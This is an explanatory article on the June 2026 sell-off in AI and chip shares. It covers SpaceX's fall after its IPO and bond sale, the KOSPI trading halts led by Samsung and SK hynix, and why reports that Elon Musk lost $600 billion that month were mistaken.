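# The June 2026 fall in AI shares: SpaceX, Elon Musk's fortune and the trading halts in Seoul

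## What happened to AI shares in the last week of June 2026?

AI shares fell sharply in New York and Seoul in the week of 22 to 26 June 2026. SpaceX, the aerospace company that Elon Musk heads, fell on Monday 22 June for the third session in a row. DZRH News, in *Chip stocks plunge, but bargain-hunters limit scale of tech rout* (2026), put its loss of market value over those sessions at more than $600 billion. Musk bore only the part of that loss that matched his stake in the company, although the whole sum is often described as his. In Seoul, the main share index lost almost 10 per cent on 23 June and almost 6 per cent on 26 June, led by the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, and the Korea Exchange halted trading for 20 minutes on both days. The halts covered every share on the exchange's main market, including carmakers and shipbuilders, and on 26 June share futures and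 options as well, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Plunges 5.8% on Fears of Slowing Semiconductor Demand from Apple* (2026), although they are often described as halts in chip shares alone.

### Market value, weighted indices and memory chips

A company's market value, or market capitalisation, is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. The price comes from the latest trades, so trades in a small part of the shares change the value of all of them. When SpaceX's share price fell from $185.00 to $154.60 on 22 June, its market value fell by about a sixth, although most of its shares were not traded that day.

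A share index condenses many prices into one number. The KOSPI, the index of South Korea's main market (the "main board"), gives each company a weight equal to its share of total market value. Its move on a given day is then

index move = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where w is a company's weight and r the percentage move of its shares. Two companies dominate the sum. Caixin Global's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble Amid South Korea AI Rout* (2026) puts Samsung Electronics and SK hynix together at more than 40 per cent of the index; City AM's *Does trouble lie ahead for South Korea's star tech stocks?* has them at 58 per cent of total market value. On 23 June both shares fell by about 12.4 per cent. With a joint weight of 40 per cent they took 5 percentage points off the index by themselves, and with 58 per cent they took off about 7, out of a total fall of 9.99. The remainder came from everything else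 on the main board, which on these weights must have dropped by somewhere between 6 and 9 per cent on average.

Both companies, like Micron Technology in the United States, make memory chips. DRAM is the working memory of phones, computers and servers, and holds the data that a processor is using. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is DRAM stacked in layers and placed beside an AI processor, with a very wide connection between the two. AI processors need HBM because a large model contains billions of numbers, and ordinary memory supplies them much more slowly than the processors can do arithmetic. SK hynix takes about 58 per cent of the world's HBM revenue, with Samsung second and Micron third, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Gordon (2026) in *SK Hynix briefly tops Samsung as Korea's most valuable company*. Gordon adds that SK hynix became the exclusive supplier for two generations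 of Nvidia's AI processors, Hopper and Blackwell.

By then, the building of AI data centres had caused a worldwide shortage of memory that extended well beyond HBM. The Chinese finance portal 金融界, in *韩国股市暴跌！韩综指跌超8%，SK海力士跌超9%，三星电子跌近9%* (2026), reports that DRAM brought in $31.3 billion of Micron's $41.5 billion of revenue between March and May, and that the average price of its DRAM rose by more than 60 per cent in that quarter. Micron's managers said they could meet only half to two thirds of customer demand. Makers of phones and laptops were also paying the higher prices, which mattered on the Thursday and Friday of the week.

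### How far the shares had risen

SK hynix shares had gained almost 900 per cent in twelve months, by Gordon's figures, and the KOSPI had gained almost 180 per cent. The index rose 75.6 per cent in 2025 to 4,214.1, as City AM notes, and then more than doubled in under six months. It touched 9,385.59 during trading on Friday 19 June, an all-time high according to Financial News' *Shaken KOSPI Holds Above 9,000 as SK hynix Strength Eases Losses* (2026), and closed at a record 9,114.55 on Monday 22 June. SK hynix was also Korea's most valuable company for that one day, at about $1.35 trillion against Samsung's $1.34 trillion.

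American chip shares had also risen sharply. Micron was up nearly 300 per cent since the start of the year, according to The Star's *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower, dragged by Alphabet and megacap tech* (2026). The Philadelphia semiconductor index, the usual measure of US-traded chip shares, had reached its low on 30 March, during the war with Iran. Even after falling steeply on 23 June, it was 72 per cent above that low, DZRH News reported. Two days later it was heading for its strongest quarter on record, according to CommBank's *Wall St split as slide in big tech hits Nasdaq* (2026). The week's losses therefore mostly reversed gains made in the previous few weeks or months, and hurt people who had bought in June far more than those who had bought in March.

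### 22 and 23 June

The figures in the table are percentage changes from the previous session's close. Seoul is 13 hours ahead of New York in summer, and its regular session ends at 3:30 p.m., or 2:30 a.m. in New York. On any given date, the Korean market therefore closes before the American one opens. Seoul's session on the 23rd followed New York's Monday session, and investors already knew about Seoul's fall when New York opened on the 23rd.

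| | 22 June | 23 June | 24 June | 25 June | 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOSPI | +0.7 | −9.99 | +3.26 | +5.42 | −5.81 |
| Samsung Electronics | – | −12.31 | +9.84 | +5.29 | −5.30 |
| SK hynix | +5.6 | −12.47 | +0.98 | +13.06 | −8.36 |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | about +2 | −7.9 | −0.2 | +3.6 | −5.3 |
| Micron | +6.8 | −13.2 | −0.4 | +15.7 | −6.7 |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.3 | −2.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

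On Monday, shares in SpaceX and the big technology companies fell, while chip shares rose. SpaceX launched its first bond sale that day, and its shares fell 16.4 per cent, their largest one-day drop since they began trading earlier in June. Bloomingbit's *Nasdaq Falls 1.3% as Alphabet, Amazon Slide; Dow Rises* puts the fall over three trading days at about 24 per cent. That is consistent with the $600 billion loss in value, since a company worth a little over $2 trillion after a 24 per cent fall would have been worth about $2.7 trillion before it. Roughly three fifths of the loss came on Monday and the rest the week before. At $154.60, the shares were still above the initial public offering price of $135.

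Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 5 per cent after news that John Jumper, a leading researcher at Google DeepMind, was leaving for the AI company Anthropic. Amazon lost 4.75 per cent, Microsoft 3.18 and Meta 2.32. These four are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and so buy AI chips in bulk. Shares in their suppliers rose the same day, Micron by 6.8 per cent and Intel by 5.2. The Philadelphia index must have gained about 2 per cent, judging by its moves on the other four days and its total for the week in *Weekly Wrap* (2026), from the market-news service Briefing.com.

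Chip shares turned downward in Seoul on Tuesday. The KOSPI opened 0.34 per cent lower and briefly rose above Monday's record close, according to *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%* (Jun, 2026). It then slid for the rest of the session. At about 2:33 p.m. the exchange halted trading because the index had been down more than 8 per cent for a full minute, which triggers a circuit breaker. The index kept falling after trading resumed and closed at 8,203.84, down 910.71 points, or 9.99 per cent. Press reports attributed the selling to profit-taking and to worries about the cost of AI data centres, SpaceX's borrowing and American interest rates.

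The falls of 12.31 per cent in Samsung and 12.47 per cent in SK hynix made the headlines, but Hyundai Motor fell almost as far, by 12.05 per cent, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop nearly 10 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026). The shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries lost 7.55 per cent and the battery maker LG Energy Solution lost 6.10 per cent. Samsung Biologics, a contract drug manufacturer, lost only 1.70 per cent. The KOSDAQ, the index of Korea's smaller share market, fell 7.94 per cent.

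Hours later the selling reached New York, where it affected a much narrower range of shares. The Philadelphia index fell 7.9 per cent. Micron lost 13.2 per cent and Sandisk, another memory maker, 13.6 per cent. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, lost 4.1 per cent, which took its market value below $5 trillion. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 2.2 per cent. The S&P 500, the index of large American companies, fell 1.4 per cent, but a version that gives every company the same weight fell only 0.4 per cent. Six of the index's eleven sectors rose, as did Microsoft and IBM. SpaceX dipped below $150, the price at which its shares had first traded, then recovered to close 0.9 per cent up. SpaceX and the chip makers had their worst days of the week on different days, each while the other was rising, which is evidence against accounts of a single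 crash in all AI shares.

### The rebound of 24 and 25 June

On Wednesday in Seoul, the KOSPI fell to 8,080.99 shortly after noon, about 1.5 per cent below Tuesday's close, according to Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Rebounds After Intraday Dip... Samsung Electronics Up, SK hynix Down* (2026). It then recovered to close 3.26 per cent up. Samsung accounted for nearly all of the gain, rising 9.84 per cent on hopes that it would buy back its own shares, while SK hynix rose 0.98 per cent, as Kim (2026) reports in *KOSPI Rebounds 3% After Market Plunge… SamsungElectronics Closes Up 10%*. Shares in New York barely moved while investors waited for Micron's quarterly results, due after the close.

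Micron reported revenue of $41.5 billion, far above the $33.5 billion it had forecast and the $9.3 billion of a year earlier, according to Lee and Im (2026), in *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix surge on Micron tailwind*. In Seoul on Thursday, SK hynix jumped 13.06 per cent and Samsung rose 5.29 per cent. The KOSPI reached 9,044.04 before closing at 8,930.30, up 5.42 per cent.

By that evening the two chip shares had recovered all of Tuesday's loss. SK hynix closed at 2,917,000 won and Samsung at 358,500 won (Han, 2026, *KOSPI Nears Reclaiming the 9,000 Level*). The daily moves imply Monday closes of about 2,919,000 and 353,500 won, so SK hynix was level with its price before the crash and Samsung was slightly above it. The KOSPI was still 2 per cent short of its record because the rest of the market had recovered less. The KOSDAQ fell by 2.36 per cent on Thursday. If Samsung and SK hynix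 make up 58 per cent of the main board's value, they accounted for nearly all of Thursday's rise in the KOSPI; if they make up 40 per cent, they accounted for about two thirds of it.

Micron's shares rose 15.7 per cent in New York on Thursday and Sandisk's rose about 22 per cent. The Philadelphia index gained 3.6 per cent by Briefing.com's figures, or 3.2 per cent by CommBank's. Companies that buy memory fared worse. Apple fell 6.1 per cent after it raised iPad and MacBook prices to cover the cost of memory and storage chips, and Microsoft, which also announced price increases, fell 3.5 per cent. Their losses outweighed the chip makers' gains in the Nasdaq Composite, which fell 0.5 per cent.

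### 26 June

Chip shares fell again on Friday, as Apple's price rises led investors to ask whether expensive memory chips would drive customers away. The KOSPI opened down 1.31 per cent. The exchange halted trading at 12:10 p.m., with the index down 8.19 per cent at 8,198.33. The index fell as low as 8,126.84, 9.00 per cent below Thursday's close, but recovered about a third of that loss in the afternoon and closed down 5.81 per cent at 8,411.21. This was the first time circuit breakers had halted the Korean market twice in one week, according to *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips* (Jun, 2026).

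The nine-per-cent falls often reported for Samsung and SK hynix that Friday were midday figures from stories about the trading halt, and neither share closed at that level. At 12:13 p.m. Seoul time, three minutes into the halt, 金融界 reported that SK hynix was down more than 9 per cent and Samsung nearly 9. Half an hour later, the Korean daily 서울신문 reported that both were down in the nine-per-cent range, although the headline of its article, *파랗게 질린 코스피…'삼전닉스' -10%에 또 서킷브레이커* (2026), gave the fall as 10 per cent.

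At 1:14 p.m. SK hynix was down 9.05 per cent and Samsung 7.67 per cent (Kim, 2026, *Kospi triggers circuit breaker for 5th time this year*). After another wave of selling, they were down 10.83 and 9.21 per cent at 1:50 p.m. (Kim, 2026, *KOSPI Falls 8% on Heavy Foreign Selling*). Samsung's low for the day was around 10 per cent below its previous close (Kim, 2026, *Kospi plunges 5.8% to 8,411*), which works out at roughly 323,000 won. It recovered nearly half of that loss to close at 339,500 won, down 5.30 per cent. SK hynix recovered less and closed at 2,673,000 won, down 8.36 per cent.

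The selling was broad again, though milder than on Tuesday. On the main board, 780 shares fell and 111 rose (Park, 2026, *KOSPI Plummets Over 5%, Falls Below 8,400 Mark*). Hyundai Motor fell 4.47 per cent and LG Energy Solution fell 5.82 per cent.

New York repeated Tuesday's pattern on a smaller scale. The Philadelphia index fell 5.3 per cent and Micron fell 6.7 per cent after a report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, might delay its share listing until 2027. But software shares rose, and Microsoft gained 5.7 per cent, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell only 0.2 per cent. SpaceX closed at $153.23, almost unchanged on the day but down about 17 per cent for the week, and nearly all of that fall came on Monday.

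From Friday to Friday, the losses were smaller than the worst days suggest. The Philadelphia index lost 7.9 per cent and the Nasdaq Composite 4.6, while the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies, gained 1.0. Micron moved by more than 6 per cent on four of the five days but ended at $1,132.33, less than two dollars below where it had started. The KOSPI lost 7.1 per cent, but at 8,411 points it was still almost exactly double its level at the end of 2025.

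## Did Elon Musk lose $600 billion?

Musk did not lose $600 billion in June. Chauhan (2026), in *Nasdaq 100 set to shed over $1 trillion as tech selloff deepens*, reported for Reuters on 23 June that SpaceX had lost more than $600 billion in value. Musk owns about 38 per cent of the company, so his share of that loss was roughly $230 billion. His fortune did not fall more than $600 billion below its June peak until late July.

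No known report from 23 June gives $600 billion as Musk's own loss. The earliest to give him a loss of that size is Benzinga's *Musk's Net Worth Down By More Than $600 Billion* (2026), published on 26 July, when the figure was correct. Readers may have confused Musk's loss with SpaceX's because the two appeared side by side in June. For instance, IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Crash Wipes More Than Warren Buffett's Net Worth* (2026) cites Forbes's estimate that Musk lost $152.3 billion on 22 June, then in the next sentence puts SpaceX's loss at roughly $600 billion.

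### What he lost on 22 June

Musk held about 4.8 billion SpaceX shares and 350 million share options, according to Forbes figures that Business Today cites. Each option gives him the right to buy a share for $8.40, and is worth roughly the market price minus that amount. As long as SpaceX trades well above $8.40, an option loses a dollar whenever a share does. The price fell by $30.40 on 22 June, from $185.00 to $154.60, so his losses were about

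shares: 4.8 billion × $30.40 = $146 billion

options: 0.35 billion × $30.40 = $11 billion

The total of $157 billion is 3 per cent above Forbes's figure of $152.3 billion. Rounded holdings and small moves in his other assets could explain the gap. For Musk to lose $600 billion in a day, SpaceX shares would have had to fall by about $117, or $125 excluding the options. They would then have closed between $60 and $68, around half the IPO price.

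Several outlets also wrongly reported that Musk lost $240 billion that Monday. Quartz (2026) took the figure from Barron's, and it also appears in Khaosod English's *Musk loses trillionaire status as SpaceX stock slump* (2026) and Fox Business's *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune* (Compton, 2026). A one-day loss of that size would have required a fall of about $47 a share. *SpaceX's drop-off sees Elon Musk's net worth fall $240 billion* (Pringle, 2026) gives the right period. Bloomberg's estimate of his fortune fell from $1.32 trillion on 16 June to $1.08 trillion after Monday's close.

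SpaceX closed at $201.80 on 16 June, its highest close of the month, and had fallen $47.20 by 22 June. That fall reduced the value of Musk's shares and options by $243 billion, and the value of all of SpaceX's roughly 13.1 billion shares by about $620 billion, which matches the Reuters figure. The $240 billion is therefore Musk's part of the $600 billion the whole company lost in market value over those three sessions. The Free Press Journal reports that Musk lost more than $300 billion, which is also correct, because it counts from the highest price during trading on 16 June, $225.64, rather than the close.

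### How Bloomberg and Forbes value a fortune

Most reports of Musk's wealth come from the Bloomberg Billionaires Index or Forbes's real-time list. Bloomberg and Forbes both multiply his shares in listed companies by the market price and add the value of his options. Unlisted companies, such as his tunnelling firm, the Boring Company, have no market price, so they estimate one, usually from similar listed businesses, and often apply a discount because such stakes are hard to sell.

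Bloomberg recalculates fortunes once a day, after the New York close. On 23 June it did so at 5:30 p.m., according to Khaosod English. Forbes updates the value of listed holdings every five minutes during trading, using prices that are 15 minutes old. A brief spike in a share price can therefore produce a record fortune at Forbes that never appears at Bloomberg.

Musk's stake in Tesla, the electric-car maker he also runs, is harder to count than his stake in SpaceX. His *Schedule 13G* (2026), a regulatory filing of 17 June, lists 413.2 million Tesla shares in his trust and another 286.4 million restricted shares. The restricted shares came from a 2018 pay award, which gave him options on 304 million shares at $23.34 each. He exercised all of them on 16 June, when Tesla closed at $404.66, for a paper gain of about $116 billion, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk gets a $116 billion Tesla payday*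 (2026). Tesla kept 17.5 million of the shares to cover the exercise price. Musk cannot sell the rest until January 2028, and to earn them he must stay in a senior role at Tesla until then.

The table below uses these holdings to rebuild the published totals. It values them at full market prices, in billions of dollars, and leaves out Musk's smaller companies and any debts. The Tesla values for 22 and 23 June are based on Bloomberg's figure of $158 billion for his stake after the close on 23 June, reported by Quartz, and on Tesla's 5.8 per cent fall that day.

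| | 16 June, day's high | 16 June, close | 22 June, close | 23 June, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX share price | $225.64 | $201.80 | $154.60 | $156.11 |
| 4.8 billion SpaceX shares | 1,083 | 969 | 742 | 749 |
| 350 million SpaceX options | 76 | 68 | 51 | 52 |
| 413 million Tesla shares | 167 | 167 | 168 | 158 |
| Tesla award of 2018 | 116 | 116 | 116 | left out |
| Total | 1,442 | 1,320 | 1,077 | 959 |
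| Published figure | 1,450 (Forbes) | 1,320 to 1,330 (Bloomberg) | 1,080 (Bloomberg) | 957 (Bloomberg), 962 (Forbes) |

The rebuilt totals are within 1 per cent of the published ones. The two trackers' June peaks differ almost entirely because they use share prices from different times of day. Forbes's $1.45 trillion is based on the highest price during trading on 16 June, and Bloomberg's figure is based on the closing price, which was $24 lower. The match between the rebuilt and published totals also suggests that neither tracker discounts Musk's listed shares for the difficulty of selling so many.

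Both totals exclude large share awards that Musk has not yet earned. Pringle reports that SpaceX will give him another billion shares if it reaches a series of market values up to $7.5 trillion and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Tesla granted him 423.7 million performance shares in 2025, and he disclaims ownership of them in his June filing.

### Why he stopped being a trillionaire on a day when SpaceX rose

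On 23 June both trackers put Musk's fortune below $1 trillion for the first time since SpaceX listed on 12 June. *Elon Musk was the world's first trillionaire for 12 days* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimate as $957 billion and Forbes's as $962 billion. Most accounts blamed falling share prices. Outlook Business, for example, attributed a drop of $118 billion in Bloomberg's figure to the selloff in SpaceX.

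But SpaceX rose 1 per cent that Tuesday to close at $156.11, according to RTHK's *US market dragged by tech weakness* (2026). That rise added about $8 billion to the value of Musk's holding, while Tesla's fall cost him about $10 billion. Together the two shares account for a loss of about $2 billion, so the other $116 billion must have come from somewhere else.

Herald Business reports that Forbes stopped counting about $116 billion of restricted Tesla shares because Musk will receive them outright only if he stays at the company until 2028. Press reports give no such explanation from Bloomberg, but its figures suggest that it made the same change. Its estimate fell by $118 billion, which equals the $116 billion of restricted shares plus a $2 billion loss on the two stocks. Bloomberg's $158 billion for Tesla also fits the 413 million shares in Musk's trust at about $382 each. If that figure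 covered all 700 million shares, including the restricted ones, it would imply a Tesla price of about $226, which is far too low for a stock that had closed above $400 a week earlier.

The trackers counted the award towards Musk's fortune while it consisted of options but stopped when he exercised them, although his economic interest in Tesla hardly changed. Had they kept counting it, his fortune would have been about $1.07 trillion after Tuesday's close. SpaceX's fall had brought his fortune close enough to $1 trillion for the change in counting to take it below that level, but the fall alone would have left him a trillionaire that day.

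### From June to December

Musk's fortune kept shrinking. Bloomberg put it at $946 billion on 24 June, Compton reports, and at $876 billion on 13 July. *Elon Musk said money doesn't matter* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Musk called himself a "(Former) Trillionaire" on his social network X on 24 July. Gioino dates Musk's fall below $1 trillion to 1 July, a week after both trackers had recorded it.

By 26 July Bloomberg's estimate of Musk's fortune was $719 billion, about $601 billion below its June peak. The rankings now showed the loss that had been wrongly attributed to June. *Elon Musk's fortune slumps to pre-SpaceX IPO levels after rout* (Maloney, 2026) gives a figure of $684 billion on 1 August, about $646 billion below Bloomberg's peak. By then SpaceX had fallen 46 per cent from its highest close, and Tesla had dropped after poor quarterly results. In the last days of July Forbes, whose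 peak estimate was higher, put his loss from that peak at about $750 billion.

Part of this loss still came from the change in how Musk's restricted shares were counted. At Tesla's price on 1 August, those shares were worth about $89 billion. With them included, his fortune was around $773 billion, about $560 billion below Bloomberg's peak, so he had not quite lost $600 billion since the close of 16 June. Measured from Forbes's peak, he had lost $600 billion even with the restricted shares included.

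Musk became a trillionaire again on 5 October, when SpaceX rose nearly 8 per cent and lifted Bloomberg's estimate of his fortune from $976.9 billion to $1.04 trillion (Burleigh, 2026, *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*). His fortune later fell back below $1 trillion. Falling technology shares cut the wealth of the leading billionaires by $273 billion in the month before Forbes's November list (Martignoni, 2026, *Las 10 personas más ricas del mundo en noviembre de 2026*). On 1 December Forbes put Musk at $890 billion, $22 billion more than a month earlier (InternetUA, 2026, *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд*). Bloomberg put him above $900 billion on 3 December (NEWSru.co.il, 2026, *BBI*). He was still the richest person in the world by more than $500 billion, though his fortune was more than $400 billion below its June peak.

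### What paper wealth measures

All these figures are paper wealth, the value of a person's holdings at current prices, whether or not they could sell at those prices. The distinction hardly matters for a small investor, because selling a few hundred shares does not move the market, but it matters for Musk. At the end of July, investors betting against SpaceX had sold short 219.3 million of its shares, which Maloney notes was more than a third of the shares available for public trading. The free float was therefore below about 660 million shares, and Musk's 4.8 billion were more than seven times as many. The price at which a few hundred million shares change hands is a poor guide to what he could get for several billion. Trying to sell them quickly would push the price down, especially because buyers would wonder why the founder was leaving.

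Musk's gains in June were as notional as his losses in July, because he neither received the money in cash nor paid it out. His fortune was $696 billion on 10 June, the day before SpaceX set its IPO price, and had risen by $620 billion by the close of 16 June, four trading days later, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Is Nearly a Third of the Way* (2026). By 1 August, the ranking put his fortune $12 billion below its 10 June level.

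Musk can still use his paper wealth as collateral for loans, and a higher share price lets him borrow more. Electrek estimates that he will owe around $45 billion in federal tax on the Tesla award, and notes that he has usually paid large tax bills by selling Tesla stock or borrowing against it. Since he cannot sell the restricted shares before 2028, the price of his other shares affects how easily he can pay.

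A ranking by net worth is a worse measure of control. Forbes removed the restricted Tesla shares from its total in June, but Musk can already vote them. Together with the shares in his trust, they gave him 19.9 per cent of Tesla, according to his filing, compared with about 11 per cent without them. In the week his published fortune fell below $1 trillion, he had more voting power at Tesla than at the start of the month.

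## Why did SpaceX shares fall so soon after they were listed?

SpaceX shares rose by half in their first three days of trading, then lost about 70 per cent of that gain over the next three. Most press accounts blamed a bond sale that the company launched days after its IPO, which investors read as a sign of heavy AI spending to come. The bond sale probably set off the worst day's selling. But the June peak now looks like the anomaly, because SpaceX has since reported better results than analysts expected and its shares still trade near their IPO price.

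### The listing

SpaceX raised $75 billion on 11 June by selling 555.6 million shares at $135 each, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The banks that ran the sale had an option to buy another 83.3 million shares, which brought the total to about $86 billion, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). No IPO had ever raised more. Trading began at $150 on Friday 12 June. On Tuesday 16 June the shares reached $225.64 before closing at $201.80, 49 per cent above the offer price.

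SpaceX shares fell about 5 per cent on Wednesday and another 3.56 per cent on Thursday, when they closed at $185.00, according to the news service RTTNews. The American markets were shut on Friday for a holiday. The shares had therefore lost about $17 of the three-session total of $47 before the steep fall on Monday 22 June.

*Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026) gives a higher closing price for 16 June, $211.39. That would make the three-session loss 27 per cent, whereas Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *SpaceX is raising its first-ever bond days after a record IPO* puts it at nearly 24 per cent.

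### What the company earned and spent

SpaceX launches rockets and runs the satellite internet service Starlink. Since February 2026 it has also owned xAI, Musk's AI company, which had already absorbed the social network X. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, because Musk controlled all of these businesses, SpaceX recast its past accounts as if they had always been one. The figures for 2025 therefore include the AI losses from before the merger. The venture capitalist Tunguz took this breakdown from the prospectus, and the AI operating loss is calculated from his margin of −199 per cent.

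| 2025, billions of dollars | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 11.4 | +4.4 | 4.2 |
| Space | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| AI | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |

Total revenue was $18.7 billion, about a third more than in 2024, Fortune (2026) reported when the prospectus came out in May. The net loss was $4.9 billion. SpaceX spent more on buildings and equipment than it took in from customers, and the AI part of that spending had grown from $463 million in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What’s Really Coming Next* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, the company lost $4.3 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion, spent $10.1 billion on capital projects and owed $29.1 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

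At $135 a share, SpaceX had a market value of about $1.77 trillion, or 95 times its 2025 revenue. By the close on 16 June the multiple had risen to 141, although SpaceX had published no results in between. Investors had known about the losses for almost a month by then, so the losses alone cannot explain why the shares rose until 16 June and fell from the 17th.

### A free float of 5 per cent

The IPO put about 639 million of SpaceX's 13.1 billion shares on the market, including the banks' extra shares, for a free float of just under 5 per cent. The earlier holders had signed lock-up agreements, which barred them from selling for set periods.

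A float this small magnifies any change in demand. At the closing price on 16 June, the float was worth about $129 billion and the whole company $2.64 trillion. Investors who wanted to put another $13 billion into SpaceX would have been trying to buy a tenth of the available shares, but only half a per cent of the company. In an ordinary market, owners who thought $200 was too high would have sold to them and slowed the rise, but most of SpaceX's owners could not sell. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, could also have slowed it somewhat, but a small float leaves fewer shares to borrow.

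The same arithmetic applies when the price falls. Sellers of $13 billion of shares have to find buyers for a tenth of the float, and in June those buyers had a good reason to wait, because SpaceX had published the dates on which far more shares would become available to sell. The table follows the timetable in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a preliminary prospectus from early June, with days counted from 11 June.

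| Date | Shares released, at most |
|---|---|
| 6 August, after the second-quarter results | 912 million |
| 20 August | 319 million |
| 9 and 10 September | 378 million |
| 24 September, 9 October and 24 October | 985 million in all |
| 22 October, after the third-quarter results | 1.3 billion |
| 8 December | 798 million |
| During 2027, large holders other than Musk | 1.8 billion in all |
| 12 June 2027, Musk | 6.4 billion, including options |

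By the end of October, up to 3.9 billion more shares could reach the market, six times the original float. Holders who are free to sell may keep their shares, but Morningstar's *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave of stock* warned that the steady flow of possible sales could put downward pressure on the price.

Under a new Nasdaq rule, SpaceX would qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 days of trading, in early July, and funds that track the index would then have to buy the shares. Traders who bought in June to sell to those funds may also have added to the early rise.

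### The bond

Reports that SpaceX was preparing to borrow at least $20 billion appeared on Thursday 18 June, two days after the peak. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX’s Next Big Raise* (2026) has a timestamp equivalent to 4:35 p.m. in New York, just after the market closed. News of the borrowing therefore does not explain Wednesday's fall, and probably explains little of Thursday's. Monday was the first full session after the news, and SpaceX formally opened the bond sale that day, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026).

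SpaceX (2026) set the terms on 23 June and raised $25 billion in five parts:

| Due | Amount, billions of dollars | Interest rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 7.0 | 5.350 |
| 2033 | 6.0 | 5.650 |
| 2036 | 6.0 | 5.875 |
| 2046 | 2.5 | 6.600 |
| 2056 | 3.5 | 6.650 |

The interest comes to about $1.46 billion a year. Most of the principal replaced existing debt. SpaceX said it would first repay a bridge loan, a short-term loan used until longer-term borrowing is arranged, and spend the rest on general purposes. The bridge loan stood at $20 billion and had replaced expensive debt from X and xAI, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*. New borrowing was therefore only about $5 billion.

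SpaceX lost about $400 billion of its market value on Monday, more than 270 times a year's interest on the bonds. The cost of the debt is too small to explain that loss, so anyone who sold because of the bonds must have been thinking about what SpaceX would spend and borrow later.

There were grounds for that reading. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Readies Its $20 Billion Bond Debut to Fund AI Ambition* (2026) described the bond sale as the expected start of "a massive borrowing spree" for AI. SpaceX was seeking more money just after raising $86 billion, while other technology companies were also borrowing heavily for data centres. It had also agreed to acquire Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for about $60 billion in shares. At $185 a share, SpaceX would have to issue roughly 320 million new shares, about half the number sold in the IPO.

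Lenders were eager to buy SpaceX's bonds, but they wanted to be paid for the risk. They placed about $89 billion of orders, three and a half times the $25 billion SpaceX borrowed, and the law firm Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering* describes the sale as the largest investment-grade debut ever. The banks were offering about 1.4 percentage points more on the ten-year bonds than on US government debt, a relatively wide premium according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026).

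The order book is weak evidence about the shares, however. Lenders need SpaceX only to survive and repay a fixed sum, while shareholders who paid $200 needed it to earn profits many times larger than any it had made. Fortune (2026) reported in August that SpaceX had about $100 billion in cash, so repayment is a modest demand. SpaceX could therefore have been a safe borrower even if its shares were overpriced. The amount of debt does not seem to have been what troubled shareholders, since the shares rose slightly on 23 June, when the bond turned out larger than first reported.

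Investors were also worried about interest rates. Chauhan reported that traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates by half a percentage point by December, up from a quarter of a point two weeks earlier. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, and nearly all of SpaceX's expected profits were many years away. But the Nasdaq Composite fell far less than SpaceX on 22 June, and chip shares rose, so rates can have played only a small part.

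### Critics and defenders of the price

Some investors thought the shares were too expensive before trading began. The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension called the company "grossly overvalued". Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) pointed out that 200 companies in the S&P 500 had higher revenue than SpaceX in 2025, and that the sale depended on hopes of growth and on investors' deference to Musk.

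The complaint about deference had a basis in the company's rules. Musk owns 93.6 per cent of a class of shares with ten votes each, which gave him 84.4 per cent of all votes, according to the preliminary prospectus. Only a majority of that class can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Shareholders may not bring class actions unless SpaceX agrees. To sue directors on the company's behalf, a shareholder or group needs 3 per cent of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Of the holders listed in the prospectus, only Musk and one other director, Antonio Gracias, had that much.

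Weak shareholder rights are a reason to pay less for a share, but they explain much less about why SpaceX's price fell when it did, because buyers knew of these rules when they bid the shares up to $225.

The case for a high price depended on revenue growth. On 18 June the investment bank Oppenheimer took a more upbeat view of the company, hours before news of the bond. By mid-August analysts expected revenue of $45.9 billion for 2026, two and a half times the 2025 figure, as S&P Global (2026) reported. On that forecast the offer price was 39 times revenue, down from 95 times past revenue but still very high for a company of this size. Musk predicted revenue of $1 trillion by 2030, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

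### The share price from June to December

| 2026 | Share price | |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | $135.00 | Offer price |
| 16 June | $201.80 | Highest close of June |
| 22 June | $154.60 | Bond sale opens |
| 15 July | $135.27 | Below the offer price during the day |
| End of July | about $110 | |
| 4 August | $125.33 | Hours before the first results |
| 20 October | $147.79 | Hours before the third-quarter results |
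| 4 December | $132.01 | |

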